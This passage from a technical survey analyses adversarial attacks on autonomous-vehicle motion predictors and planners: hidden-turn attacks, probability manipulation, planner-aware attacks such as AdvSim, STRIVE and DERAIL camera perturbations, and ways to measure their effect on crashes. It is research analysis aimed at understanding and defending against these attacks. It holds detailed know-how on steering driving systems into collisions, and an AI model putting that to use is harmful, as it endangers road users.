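| Moves positions | 0.56 m | 1.9% | 73.6% | 0.42 m | 36 m/s² |
| Zhang and colleagues' search | 0.88 m | 2.0% | 70.9% | 0.45 m | 38 m/s² |
| Changes acceleration and curvature | 0.12 m | 1.8% | 72.3% | 0.07 m | 0.8 m/s² |

Only the last method produces past motion that a car could perform. Its largest change to the vehicle's past position averaged 7 cm, so a filter for suspicious paths would probably miss it.

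The collision rates come from comparing the adversarial vehicle's altered path with the AV's recorded one. No planner receives the forecasts, and the AV never brakes or steers in response. With the same paths and a perfect predictor in place of Trajectron++, the rate would still have been 72.3%. This rate comes closer to measuring real collisions than Lou and colleagues' crossing rate, in which one of the vehicles was actually parked, but it does not measure harm from a bad forecast.

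The study also gives no collision rate for the original turns. It was probably low, since the forecasts for those turns were accurate to about 12 cm and only 1.5% of those forecasts showed a collision with the AV.

The forecasts looked safe in most of the scenes with a collision. If 1.8% of all forecasts hit the AV, at most 3.6% of scenes can have had a collision in half or more of their forecasts. So in at least 68% of scenes, the vehicle was on a collision course while most forecasts showed it missing the AV. Many scenes could still have had one or two colliding forecasts out of 100, which a very cautious planner might detect.

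It's less clear that the attack deceived the predictor. An attacker who leaves the past path unchanged makes the second term of the objective zero, and can then turn into the AV after the forecast. The attack comes close to this, since it alters the past path by only 7 cm. An ordinary turn is a reasonable forecast after an ordinary approach. Much of the 72% may therefore reflect how far a driver can change course in 1.2 seconds, which would be a problem for any predictor.

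ADE does not work as a warning here because Schumann and colleagues measure it against the vehicle's original future path, which it no longer follows. Measuring against the altered path would raise ADE, but perhaps not by much. In their motion model, changing acceleration by the full 2 m/s² for 1.2 seconds shifts a car's position along its path by about 1.5 m at the end, and by 0.6 m on average. Steering could add to this, but a forecast error of 1.5 m alone would not count as a miss under the common 2 m rule.

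In the same study, moving positions to maximize ADE raised it to 4.05 m, but the share of forecasts that hit the AV fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. The largest forecasting errors thus came with fewer predicted conflicts than normal driving, while the attack that produced real collision courses left ADE almost unchanged.

Schumann and colleagues also tried to create false conflicts with realistic motion, but the share of forecasts that hit the AV rose only to about 2%. An attacker must change the forecasts to reach that 2%, but can reach the 72% for hiding conflicts without changing them, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that hiding a conflict is much easier than faking one.

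A later version of the study by Schumann and colleagues covers two predictors and several datasets, and again reports higher collision rates under attack. The group has tested its 2026 defence, which averages forecasts over randomly altered copies of the past path, only against attacks on ADE. It would probably help little against the false negative attack, because slightly altered copies of an almost normal past path should also lead to forecasts of a normal turn.

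### Separating a wrong forecast from dangerous driving

For a false conflict, comparing drives with and without the attack is usually enough, because the other vehicle does nothing dangerous in either drive. The matched test on 12 clear roads is an example.

A missed conflict requires more evidence, because the attack both makes the forecast wrong and puts a real vehicle in the AV's way. Some of the resulting crashes would happen even if the forecast were correct. To show that the forecasting error contributed to a crash, a study has to show that the AV would have avoided it with a correct forecast.

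Researchers could do this by driving each scene four times with the same planner. The adversarial vehicle moves normally in two drives and follows its altered path in the other two. In each pair, the planner receives the vehicle's true future path once and the predictor's forecast once. The crash counts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Adversarial vehicle's motion | Forecast given to the planner | Crashes in 100 scenes (invented) |
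|---|---|---|
| Normal | True path | 1 |
| Normal | Predictor's forecast | 3 |
| Adversarial | True path | 22 |
| Adversarial | Predictor's forecast | 60 |

A study that used only the predictor's forecasts would find 57 extra crashes under attack ($60-3$). But adversarial driving adds 21 crashes even when the planner knows the true path ($22-1$), because the vehicle cuts across too late for the AV to avoid it. The other 36 are the crashes that the attack adds through worse forecasts:

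$$(60-22)-(3-1)=36 .$$

The same calculation would give zero if the count with adversarial motion and the true path had been 58 instead of 22. The adversarial vehicle would then simply be ramming the AV, and a better predictor would not help. In Schumann and colleagues' test, the AV never reacts, so both adversarial rows would show 72% regardless of the forecasts.

Cao and colleagues' experiment with robust training is similar to the comparison between the two adversarial rows, but it uses a better predictor instead of the true path. In that experiment, changing the predictor removed all ten collisions.

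If the adversarial vehicle follows a fixed script, the simulator can easily supply the true path by passing the rest of the script to the planner. If the vehicle reacts to the AV, its future depends on what the AV does next, so no single path is correct in advance. The researchers should also compare the drives scene by scene, because the totals would not show a crash that happens only with the true path. In the invented example, the AV might crash in 21 scenes with both forecasts, in 39 only with the predictor's forecast and in one only with the true path.

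Even this comparison gives the AV information that no predictor could have, such as a turn the driver has not yet begun. A fifth drive would help address this by having the adversarial vehicle approach normally and then make the same late changes in acceleration and steering. If about 60 scenes still ended in a crash, the sudden turn would be causing the crashes and the altered approach would have contributed nothing. If the count fell to 30, the altered approach would account for about half of the crashes. Schumann and colleagues' 7 cm changes make this an important check for their attack.

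### The distance left for braking

A missed conflict usually becomes apparent before impact, because the other vehicle's new positions enter the predictor's history as it turns and correct the forecast. The harm then depends on how much distance the automated vehicle has left to respond.

Suppose the AV travels at speed $v$, the conflict point is a distance $d$ ahead, and the forecast reveals the conflict after a delay $\tau$. The AV covers $v\tau$ before it brakes. If it then brakes at rate $a$ and cannot stop in time, it reaches the conflict point at

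$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(d-v\tau)} .$$

An AV travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 14.1 m to stop. The table compares a conflict at that distance, similar to the moment Schumann and colleagues chose, with one 30 m away. The calculations leave out the time the brakes take to respond.

| Delay | Conflict 14.1 m ahead | Conflict 30 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Just stops | Stops 16 m short |
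| 0.1 s | Arrives at 18 km/h | Stops 14 m short |
| 0.5 s | Arrives at 39 km/h | Stops 8 m short |
| 1.0 s | Arrives at 54 km/h | Stops 1 m short |
| 1.5 s | Arrives at 54 km/h | Arrives at 37 km/h |

Braking also makes the AV arrive later, which may give a crossing vehicle time to clear the lane. But with a 0.5 s delay and the conflict 14.1 m ahead, the AV arrives less than a tenth of a second later.

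Timing therefore matters more than duration in this kind of attack. Causing a needless stop may require a forecast that stays wrong over several planning cycles, but an AV that misses a real conflict can't regain the braking distance it has lost. If it replans every half second, as in several of the earlier studies, a single wrong forecast at the last moment when it could still stop in time is enough to cause a 39 km/h impact. A separate emergency brake could shorten the delay if it detects the turning vehicle sooner than the predictor does.

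A vehicle that merges ahead of the AV and keeps moving leaves more room for error than one that crosses its path, because the AV only has to match its speed. In a hidden lane change with a 2.5 s delay, an AV travelling 5 m/s faster than the merging car closes the gap by 12.5 m before it reacts, then by another 1.6 m as it brakes at 8 m/s² to match speeds. If the merging car stopped instantly, the AV would need almost 52 m.

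## When the planner sees several possible futures

In Schumann and colleagues' test of hidden turns, one or two of the 100 forecasts for a scene may have shown the coming collision. Whether that would make an AV brake depends on how its planner combines the forecasts. Depending on the planner's rule, an attacker may have to change one predicted path, a probability, or every predicted path at once.

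### Four decision rules

Suppose the predictor outputs futures $Y_1,\dots,Y_K$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and let $c(\tau,Y)$ be the cost of plan $\tau$ if future $Y$ happens. The simplest planners use only the most probable future, $Y_m$:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\, c(\tau,Y_m).$$

MPCC, one of the two planners in Bouzidi and colleagues' experiments, works this way. The method needs little computation and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes.

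An expected-cost planner weights every future by its probability:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau \sum_k p_k\,c(\tau,Y_k).$$

A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and prepares for the most costly future:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau \max_k\, c(\tau,Y_k).$$

Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021) point out in *LookOut* that a worst-case planner would brake hard for a car that is very unlikely to cross the AV's lane. They also criticize the expected-cost rule because it commits the AV to a single long plan, even though only one of the futures will happen and the AV can replan.

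Their alternative is contingency planning, which chooses one short first action and a separate continuation for each future:

$$\tau_{0:t}^*=\arg\min_{\tau_{0:t}}\Big[\max_k c(\tau_{0:t},Y_k)+\sum_k p_k\,g(x_t,Y_k)\Big].$$

Here $\tau_{0:t}$ is the first action, $x_t$ is the AV's state when that action ends, and $g$ is the cost of the best continuation if future $Y_k$ occurs. The first action lasts about a second and must be safe in every future, while the probabilities affect only what comes after it. Cui and colleagues' planner compares about 240 first actions, each with about 260 continuations.

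Bouzidi and colleagues' other planner, RBMPCC, also uses contingency planning. It requires the same steering and acceleration in all branches up to a branching time, after which each branch has its own plan (*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, 2025).

### An attack that changes only the probabilities

Suppose an AV can either brake or continue while a car drives in the next lane. Braking always avoids a collision and carries a penalty of 5. Continuing carries a penalty of 100 if the car cuts in and none if it doesn't. If $p$ is the probability of a cut-in, continuing has an expected penalty of $100p$, so a planner that minimizes expected penalty brakes when $p$ exceeds 0.05.

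Suppose the car is going straight and an attack raises the predicted probability of a cut-in from 0.01 to 0.08 without moving either predicted path. The expected cost of continuing rises from 1 to 8, and the planner brakes for a cut-in that doesn't happen. The most probable path is still the correct one, so neither its error nor the best-of-$K$ error changes. Even the Brier penalty, which accounts for probability, rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0064.

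Now suppose the car really is about to cut in, and an attack lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1. A planner that follows the most probable future switches from braking to continuing. The expected-cost planner still brakes, because continuing has an expected cost of 10. The attacker would have to push the probability below 0.05 to make it continue. A worst-case planner would continue only if the attacker removed the cut-in from the forecasts altogether.

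As a third option, a contingency planner can wait for the next forecast. If the AV is travelling at 15 m/s and the conflict is 30 m ahead, it can stop in time by braking at 3.75 m/s² now or at 5 m/s² after half a second. Suppose the later, harder braking has a cost of 7. If the next forecast shows what the car is doing, waiting has an expected cost of $7p$, which is less than 5 whenever $p$ is below 0.71.

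| Cut-in | Predicted probability | Most probable future | Expected cost | Worst case | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, before attack | 0.01 | Continues | Continues | Brakes | Waits, then continues |
| False, under attack | 0.08 | Continues | Brakes | Brakes | Waits, then continues |
| Real, before attack | 0.6 | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Waits, then brakes |
| Real, under attack | 0.1 | Continues | Brakes | Brakes | Waits, then brakes |

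The contingency planner does best here only because the next forecast is assumed to be right. If the attacker can keep the forecast probability of a false cut-in at 0.08 until the AV has to choose, the expected cost is 8 for continuing and 7 for braking, so the AV brakes, and harder than it would have with the expected-cost planner. If the attacker can keep the probability of a real cut-in below 0.07 until then, the AV continues and collides. An attack on this planner therefore has to last beyond the branching time.

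Some planners draw random forecasts rather than using a fixed list, so their reaction depends partly on chance. With ten draws, a cut-in with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 10% of planning cycles, and one with a probability of 0.08 appears in 57%. A worst-case planner that samples forecasts this way would brake needlessly now and then without an attack, and in most cycles under attack. *Safe Motion Planning against Multimodal Distributions based on a Scenario Approach* (2021) shows that the conventional way to guard against sampled futures produces overly cautious plans when road users have several distinct options.

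The attack studies described so far change the predicted paths, and none isolates the effect of changing only their probabilities. The closest example is *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks the AV's own plan. Tiny changes to camera images alter the scores that a driving network gives to a fixed set of candidate paths, and the network switches to an unsafe one. A predictor that ranks other vehicles' possible paths may have a similar weakness, but the experiment did not test one.

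### Different planners with the same forecasts

Cui and colleagues compared contingency planning with an expected-cost planner called PLT, using the same predictor for both. Each simulated drive lasted about 18 seconds and was based on a recording of a challenging real situation. Other road users began to react once the AV's actions changed the scene. With PLT, 12.8% of drives ended in a collision and the AV covered an average of 55.9 m. Contingency planning reduced collisions to 7.9% of drives and increased the average distance to 62.7 m.

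The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. They fit a total of 164 drives, which would mean 21 collisions with PLT and 13 with contingency planning, a difference that could be due to chance. The predictor may also have favoured contingency planning, because Cui and colleagues had trained it to output futures that would lead that planner to different plans. Before this training, what appears to be the same model had 18 collisions with PLT and 15 with contingency planning.

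Bouzidi and colleagues found a larger difference in safety, but also a drawback. The table shows their results averaged over the six neural predictors, alongside their results for perfect forecasts. It includes only collisions where the AV was at fault.

| Forecasts | Planner | Collision rate | Average speed | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural predictors | MPCC (most probable future) | 13% | 9.3 m/s | 0.21 m/s³ |
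| Neural predictors | RBMPCC (contingency) | 5% | 8.2 m/s | 0.27 m/s³ |
| Perfect | MPCC | 12% | 9.2 m/s | 0.19 m/s³ |
| Perfect | RBMPCC | 2% | 8.6 m/s | 0.22 m/s³ |

Much of the gap in collision rate between RBMPCC and MPCC must come from differences other than planning for several futures. A perfect forecast contains only one future, so RBMPCC has nothing to branch over, yet its collision rate is still ten percentage points lower. For example, MPCC only penalizes closeness to other vehicles, whereas RBMPCC plans within corridors that avoid them.

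The effect of uncertainty is clearer in the speeds. When Bouzidi and colleagues replaced perfect forecasts with learned ones, RBMPCC slowed by 0.4 m/s and drove less smoothly, while MPCC's speed hardly changed. In one example, the contingency planner slowed down and kept a plan ready in case a neighbouring vehicle changed lanes. This caution would help against an attack that hides a lane change, but an attacker could also trigger it by adding a false lane change.

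*LookOut* and Bouzidi's study both tested ordinary prediction errors. *Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving with Uncertain, Multi-modal Predictions* (2023) reports a hardware experiment in which a vehicle changed lanes near two others, each with two possible futures. The vehicle was much less cautious when it planned separate responses to those futures than when it planned a single sequence of controls. None of the three studies tested deliberately corrupted forecasts.

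### Mixing normal and hostile forecasts

A planner can also generate dangerous futures itself. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, argue that predictors underestimate rare behaviour such as jaywalking because it hardly appears in their training data. Their planner, MAD, adds forecasts of such behaviour to the normal ones.

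It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until realistic paths remain. Zhao and Soatto trained the model on about 160,000 nuPlan scenes. To produce a hostile forecast, they nudge each step so that the road user who comes closest to the AV's candidate plan moves closer still. The model's training keeps the result fairly realistic. The planner then minimizes expected cost over the mixture

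$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{normal}}+w\,p_{\text{hostile}},\qquad w=0.8 .$$

The candidate plans come from PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner and colleagues. Each plan is scored against two normal forecasts and eight hostile ones aimed at that plan.

Zhao and Soatto tested MAD in closed loop on nuPlan scenes with a jaywalking pedestrian or a car running a red light. In the pedestrian scenes, the AV must slow down if the pedestrian runs. If the pedestrian walks slowly, the AV should speed up slightly and pass first, because slowing down would give the pedestrian time to step in front of it.

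Two of the comparison planners limit the predicted probability of a collision. Another uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here averages the cost over the worst half of the forecasts. In the example of the car in the next lane, CVaR would lower the braking threshold from 0.05 to 0.025.

| Planner | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-velocity forecasts | 53.3 | 82.8 | 66.2 |
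| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| CVaR | 68.3 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Collision probability at most 10% | 71.3 | 100.0 | 81.8 |
| Collision probability zero | 74.4 | 92.8 | 81.6 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| MAD | 74.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The pedestrian columns cover scenes without other vehicles. All figures are nuPlan scores out of 100, and a drive scores zero if the AV is at fault in a collision, makes too little progress, or leaves the drivable area. Zhao and Soatto do not report collisions and progress separately, so readers cannot tell how much of MAD's lead comes from safer driving and how much from less hesitation.

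The worst-case planner scored by far the highest with the running pedestrian and by far the lowest with the slow one. Its low score in the slow case may partly reflect collisions, since stopping was the dangerous choice. Caution is therefore not always safer, even leaving aside needless stops and rear-end crashes. The ordinary nuPlan benchmark would not have shown this difference, because all the comparison planners scored between 91 and 92 on it.

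MAD's lead over CVaR came mainly from jaywalking scenes with other vehicles, where MAD scored 85.5 and CVaR scored 79.2. Both scored 87.2 in the red-light test.

A planner whose forecasts are 80% hostile doesn't brake all the time, and the earlier costs suggest why. If the hostile forecasts include a collision only when the AV continues, continuing costs $80+20p$ and braking costs 5, so the AV always brakes. If they include a collision whichever plan the AV chooses, continuing costs $80+20p$ and braking costs 85. The hostile forecasts then add 80 to the cost of both plans, so the AV brakes only if the normal forecasts give the conflict a probability above 0.25. Zhao and Soatto's variations are consistent with this explanation. With only hostile forecasts, the score in the scenes without other vehicles fell from 87.1 to 62.1, below the 79.6 for normal forecasts alone.

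By the same arithmetic, raising the probability of a false cut-in from 0.01 to 0.08 would never change MAD's decision, but lowering that of a real cut-in from 0.6 to 0.1 would change it if hostile forecasts could hit both plans. These predictions come from a simplified example, as Zhao and Soatto did not attack the diffusion model.

### Hostile traffic and hostile forecasts

*World Models as Adversaries*, like Zhao and Soatto's tests, is about road users who behave dangerously. In one of its examples, two vehicles together block the space the AV was going to use, causing a collision or a near miss. A planner that handles such traffic well may still respond badly when an attack falsifies the forecast.

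AdvDO comes closest to testing several planners under a prediction attack. Cao and colleagues attacked predictors that output multiple futures, but they don't explain how either of their two planners used those futures, so their collision counts can't show which rule for using them is more robust.

No published study appears to compare the four rules under the same prediction attack. A fair comparison would keep the predictor, candidate plans and cost function the same and change only the rule. It would also need a separate attack designed against each rule. For example, an attack that maximizes the error of the most probable path would target only one of the four planners, so it would probably make the others look more robust than they are.

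### Probabilities that are wrong

All but the worst-case and most-probable-future rules depend on the exact size of the probabilities. A predictor is well calibrated if futures with a predicted probability of 0.08 happen about 8% of the time. The usual measure, which *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) applies to motion prediction, is expected calibration error. In its standard form, it sorts forecasts into groups by probability and calculates

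$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b-f_b\rvert ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts fall in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average probability and $f_b$ is how often they come true.

This average can hide errors that matter to a planner. Suppose a predictor gives certain cut-ins a probability of 0.02 when they happen 6% of the time. An expected-cost planner that brakes only above a probability of 0.05 will fail to brake for them. If these cases make up 1% of forecasts, they add only 0.0004 to the calibration error.

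Predictors can be well calibrated in ordinary traffic. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that its predictor's probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies on test data. However, it counted whichever predicted future was closest to the actual path as correct, even if none was close.

Calibration is harder to ensure in unusual situations. Each recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened, so the training data never contain the true probabilities for a scene. Cui and colleagues worked around this by training their predictor to give more probability to futures that resembled the recorded one. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) warns that predictors can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes. It proposes having the predictor forecast a part of the past that the AV has already observed, and using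 the network's response to its own error as a warning sign. An attack that changes a path by only a few centimetres might not look unfamiliar enough to trigger the warning.

A perfectly calibrated predictor can also be wrong every time someone attacks it, because calibration is an average over ordinary drives and attacks would be far too rare to affect it.

The planner can respond by allowing for error in the estimated probabilities. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) plans for the worst probabilities within a range around the estimates. If the range extends 0.03 above the estimate, the braking threshold in the cut-in example falls from 0.05 to 0.02. An attacker then has to push the estimated probability of a real conflict below 0.02 to hide it, but only has to raise that of a false one above 0.02 to make the AV brake. In the cruise-control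 method, the range narrows as the software collects more data. This suits ordinary estimation error, but more data about normal drivers does not protect against someone manipulating the forecast.

The predictor could instead supply the range. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a predictor that estimates how certain its own probabilities are. Two forecasts might both put the probability of a cut-in at 0.08, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.08. A planner that considers only expected cost would treat them the same, while one that also accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities would be more cautious about the second.

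Rough probabilities may not always make driving much worse. When Cui and colleagues gave every future the same probability, the collision rate rose from 7.9% to 9.2%, and the AV covered 60.2 m instead of 62.7 m. If there were 164 drives, the number with a collision rose from 13 to 15. The effect may be small because their contingency planner uses probabilities only for the later part of the plan.

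### Futures that are all wrong together

No planning rule can protect the AV from a conflict that is missing from every forecast. A predictor's five futures tend to share the same mistakes because one network produces them all from the same input. They are therefore more likely to all miss a conflict than five independent guesses, which would rarely do so.

In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) measured how often AgentFormer's five predicted futures leave out a possible outcome. They used 41 pairs of vehicles in nuScenes whose paths crossed or merged. In 70% of the time steps when either vehicle could still go first, the same vehicle went first in all five futures. The 70% is not a failure rate, because many of the missing outcomes were unlikely.

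The most probable future had the order wrong in 26% of time steps. More seriously, all five futures had it wrong in 11%. If the other four had each independently been wrong half the time, all five would have been wrong in $0.26\times0.5^4\approx1.6\%$ of time steps. The errors were therefore strongly correlated, even without an attack.

For two of the 41 pairs, none of the five predicted futures showed the correct order, even just before the other order became impossible. A constant-velocity prediction had the same error for one pair. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods, but they show that predicting five futures is not necessarily safer than predicting one.

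Best-of-five error did not reveal the problem. Hugenholtz and colleagues also built a reference method that was given the vehicles' future paths and varied only their speeds. Its five futures always included the correct order, yet its best-of-five error was 3.56 m, higher than AgentFormer's 2.86 m. They did not connect any of the methods to a planner, so the study doesn't show how many wrong forecasts would have led to a crash.

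A forecast normally counts as a miss only when every predicted future is wrong, and an attack can make misses more common. AdvDO raised AgentFormer's miss rate from 28% to 44% with a map, and Trajectron++'s from 41% to 77% without one. The increase suggests that a single altered path can make several predicted futures wrong at once, although some of these misses may be reasonable forecasts for a car that has changed its motion.

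A second predictor could provide a more independent set of futures, but not if its design is too similar to the first's. Cao and colleagues found that adversarial paths designed against one version of a predictor kept at least 77% of their effect on another version of the same design, with or without a map. Hostile forecasts like MAD's might fill some of the gaps, because the planner searches for a collision with each of its plans instead of relying on the predictor to forecast one. But the diffusion model starts from the same observed history as any other predictor, so an attack on that history could affect the hostile forecasts too.

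## Attacks optimized through the planner

Most of the attacks on predictors described above are optimized to cause a wrong forecast, without accounting for how the AV will react. Even the cardboard attack, which aims the false path at the AV's existing plan, does not model how that plan will change. An attacker who can run or copy the planner can score the AV's reaction directly, such as how hard it brakes or how close it comes to another car. These attacks cause many simulated crashes, but in the main studies the harm comes from other vehicles driving dangerously or from corrupted camera images, so the results are not direct evidence about prediction error.

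### From an altered path to a collision

Suppose the attacker controls a vehicle's acceleration and steering, $u$. These determine both the recent path $x$ that the AV observes and the path $q$ that the vehicle takes next. The predictor turns $x$ into a forecast $\hat y$, the planner turns $\hat y$ into a plan $\tau$, and the cost $C(\tau,q)$ is high if the plan leads to a collision. By the chain rule, the cost responds to the controls as

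$$\frac{dC}{du}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial\tau}\,\frac{\partial\tau}{\partial\hat y}\,\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{du}+\frac{\partial C}{\partial q}\,\frac{dq}{du}.$$

The long product represents harm caused by a changed forecast. The final term represents harm caused by the vehicle's real movement, such as driving into the AV's path.

This example of the product uses invented numbers. Suppose that moving the vehicle's last observed position by 0.1 m moves the forecast 0.6 m towards the AV. Each metre of that error makes the AV brake 0.5 m/s² harder, and each extra 1 m/s² of braking brings it 2 m closer to the car behind after two seconds. The 0.1 m change then shrinks the gap to the car behind by $0.6\times0.5\times2=0.6$ m. An attack that maximizes ADE increases only the 0.6 m forecast shift. If the planner ignores this vehicle, the 0.5 becomes zero and the gap stays the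 same, however large the forecasting error.

### Planners without a usable gradient

The factor $\partial\tau/\partial\hat y$ is often the obstacle. If the planner switches abruptly between options, as in the cone example, this derivative is zero except at the jumps. The attacker may also have no access to the planner's code.

If the planner scores a fixed list of candidate paths, an attacker who knows the scores can replace the choice with a weighted average during the search:

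$$\hat\tau=\sum_v\frac{e^{\beta\ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\ell_j}}\,\tau^{(v)},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score of candidate $\tau^{(v)}$ and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the top candidate. Suppose one candidate covers 30 m and has a score of 2, while another covers 15 m and has a score of 1. The planner picks the first. With $\beta=1$, the average is 26.0 m. If an attack raises the lower score to 1.1, the planner still picks the first candidate, but the average falls to 25.7 m, so the attacker can see that the change helps.

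Black-box search needs only the planner's output. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) altered a nearby vehicle's motion, simulated what the AV's lidar would then record, ran the complete driving system and scored its plan. It used the scores to choose the next alteration. For a system called P3, the collision rate rose from 8.5% in the original scenes to 28.5% after 75 tries with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the earlier scores. A genetic algorithm reached only 23.3% after 1,600 tries.

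The other option is to use a differentiable approximation of the planner, as Rempe and colleagues did in STRIVE, their attack from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. A neural traffic model moves all the vehicles, including an approximate AV that the researchers keep adjusting to match the real planner's latest drive. The attack follows gradients through this approximation, and its objective gives the most weight to the vehicle and moment closest to a collision.

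STRIVE raised the rule-based planner's collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4% in scenes that Rempe and colleagues had selected as likely to produce a useful crash. An alternative that estimated gradients from the planner's outputs was about 40 times slower, taking several hours per scene.

In both AdvSim and STRIVE, the altered vehicles can cut in or turn across the AV's path, so the crashes may result from the maneuvers themselves, wrong forecasts or both.

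### A copy of the planner's own network

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* uses a closer copy. The targets, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, are end-to-end planners (networks that turn sensor data into a plan). Attacking them directly would require new camera footage for every change in the adversarial vehicle's motion. Rendering a 5.4-second scene from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, so 50 attacks with about 60 attempts each would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

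The researchers instead copied and froze the part of the network that chooses the path, $f_{\text{head}}$. They then trained a small adapter, $A$, to supply its input from a description $b$ of the true positions, lanes and AV state:

$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}(A(b)).$$

The training minimizes

$$\lVert A(b)-c\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert\hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is what the real network's perception part passes to $f_{\text{head}}$ in the same scene and $\tau$ is the real plan. With this copy, the search for 50 attacks took about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering the finished scenes took another 70.

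Each attack optimizes one vehicle's acceleration and steering. The objective draws the vehicle towards the path that the copy of the planner produces for the AV, and makes both reach the meeting point at the same time. It also penalizes leaving the road, hitting others and unrealistic motion. The copy replans several times as the vehicle moves, so the attack accounts for the AV's expected reaction.

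The copy is useful but imprecise. In ordinary nuScenes scenes, its plans differed from the real ones by an average of 0.62 m for SparseDrive and 0.64 m for DiffusionDrive, about as much as the real plans differed from human driving. When the copy's plan led to a collision, the real plan also did in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. The copy missed more than 40% of the real planners' collisions.

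In the finished attack scenes, the real SparseDrive hit the adversarial vehicle in 32 of 50 cases and DiffusionDrive hit it in 26 of 50. The researchers do not report results for the same scenes with that vehicle driving normally. But in ordinary scenes, SparseDrive's plans led to a collision only 1.6% of the time and DiffusionDrive's only 1.3%, so the attacks probably caused most of these crashes.

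The harm here starts with truly dangerous driving, and it is unknown whether misprediction adds to it. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of dangerous encounters. The researchers call these crashes planning failures, but a network can detect a car and still mispredict where it is going, and they would count the resulting crash as a planning failure too.

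### Opponents that learn to react

The attackers in *World Models as Adversaries* respond to the AV during the drive. They come from a traffic model that generates each road user's motion step by step. The researchers give up to two vehicles an attacker role and train the model against a frozen planner, Plan-R1. They then freeze the attackers and train the planner against them. The two stages approximate the game

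$$\max_{\text{planner}}\ \min_{\text{attackers}}\ \mathbb E[U],$$

where $U$ rewards the AV's progress and penalizes collisions and other safety violations.

This method does not need the planner's gradient. The researchers run a scene with a set of attackers $S$, run it again with attacker $i$ driving normally, and reward that attacker for the difference:

$$\Delta_i=U(S\setminus\{i\})-U(S).$$

Suppose the AV's utility is 0.9 with no attackers, 0.8 with only the first attacker, 0.9 with only the second and 0.4 with both. If the second attacker drove normally instead, the utility would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, so its reward is 0.4 even though it is harmless alone. Attackers also receive a reward for their joint effect, so they can learn to block the AV together.

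In the matched test mentioned earlier, hostile traffic modestly lowered the average driving score across seven planners, from 70.2 to 67.5 out of 100. The progress component fell by 4.6 points and the time-to-collision component by 3.6, but the collision component fell by only 0.4 and improved for two planners. The attackers mostly obstructed the AVs and left them less room. The simulator also limited the attackers by replacing about half of their proposed movements with normal driving after feasibility checks.

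Training against the attackers raised Plan-R1's score in hostile traffic from 71.7 to 74.5. Its score in normal traffic also rose, from 75.9 to 77.7, which means much of the gain was not specific to attacks. After this training, the planner was more cautious. In normal traffic, the collision component of its score rose from 89.2 to 93.4, while the progress component fell from 87.9 to 83.6.

As in the previous study, the other vehicles create real danger, but one side experiment comes closer to testing misprediction. The researchers compared normal and hostile versions of the internal traffic model that the trained planner uses to anticipate other vehicles. In difficult scenes with replayed traffic, the driving score was 79.4 with the normal model and 80.1 with the hostile one. Pessimistic forecasts made little difference, although the paper describes the swap inconsistently, once as a change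 made only when the planner runs and once as a change in training.

### Camera changes that alter the choice of path

*Off the Rails* alters the AV's camera images and leaves the traffic unchanged. The attack, DERAIL, targets DiffusionDrive and three versions of another end-to-end planner, GTRS. All four score a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths and follow the highest-scoring one without a separate safety check. The attacker knows the network's internals and may change each pixel of the front camera image by up to 8/255, about 3% of the pixel's range.

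The objective uses the weighted average of candidates described above and rewards three kinds of motion: fast forward driving, sideways drift and abrupt braking. The forward term, for example, is

$$L_{\text{forward}}=\frac1T\sum_t x_t-\gamma\sum_t\lvert y_t\rvert,$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the planned positions ahead and to the side, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack discourages steering.

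No term in the attack's objective contains the positions of other road users. The attack pushes the AV to drive fast and straight, which causes a collision if something is in the way. The three goals also conflict. In a smaller test, removing the forward term reduced collisions for all four planners, while removing the braking term increased collisions for three of them.

DERAIL raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 38%. The test used NAVSIM, which gives the planner no new images to replan from, so this open-loop figure may overstate the harm. A fixed pattern digitally pasted onto another vehicle, which had to work across many scenes, raised the rate only from 1.3% to 13.6%. With a random pattern, the rate was 2.2%.

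The attack causes harm by corrupting the input used to make the plan. The altered pixels might hide a car, distort an internal forecast or simply shift the scores in favour of a different path. The experiment does not separate these possibilities, so it cannot show what a prediction error would do.

### More harm under equal conditions

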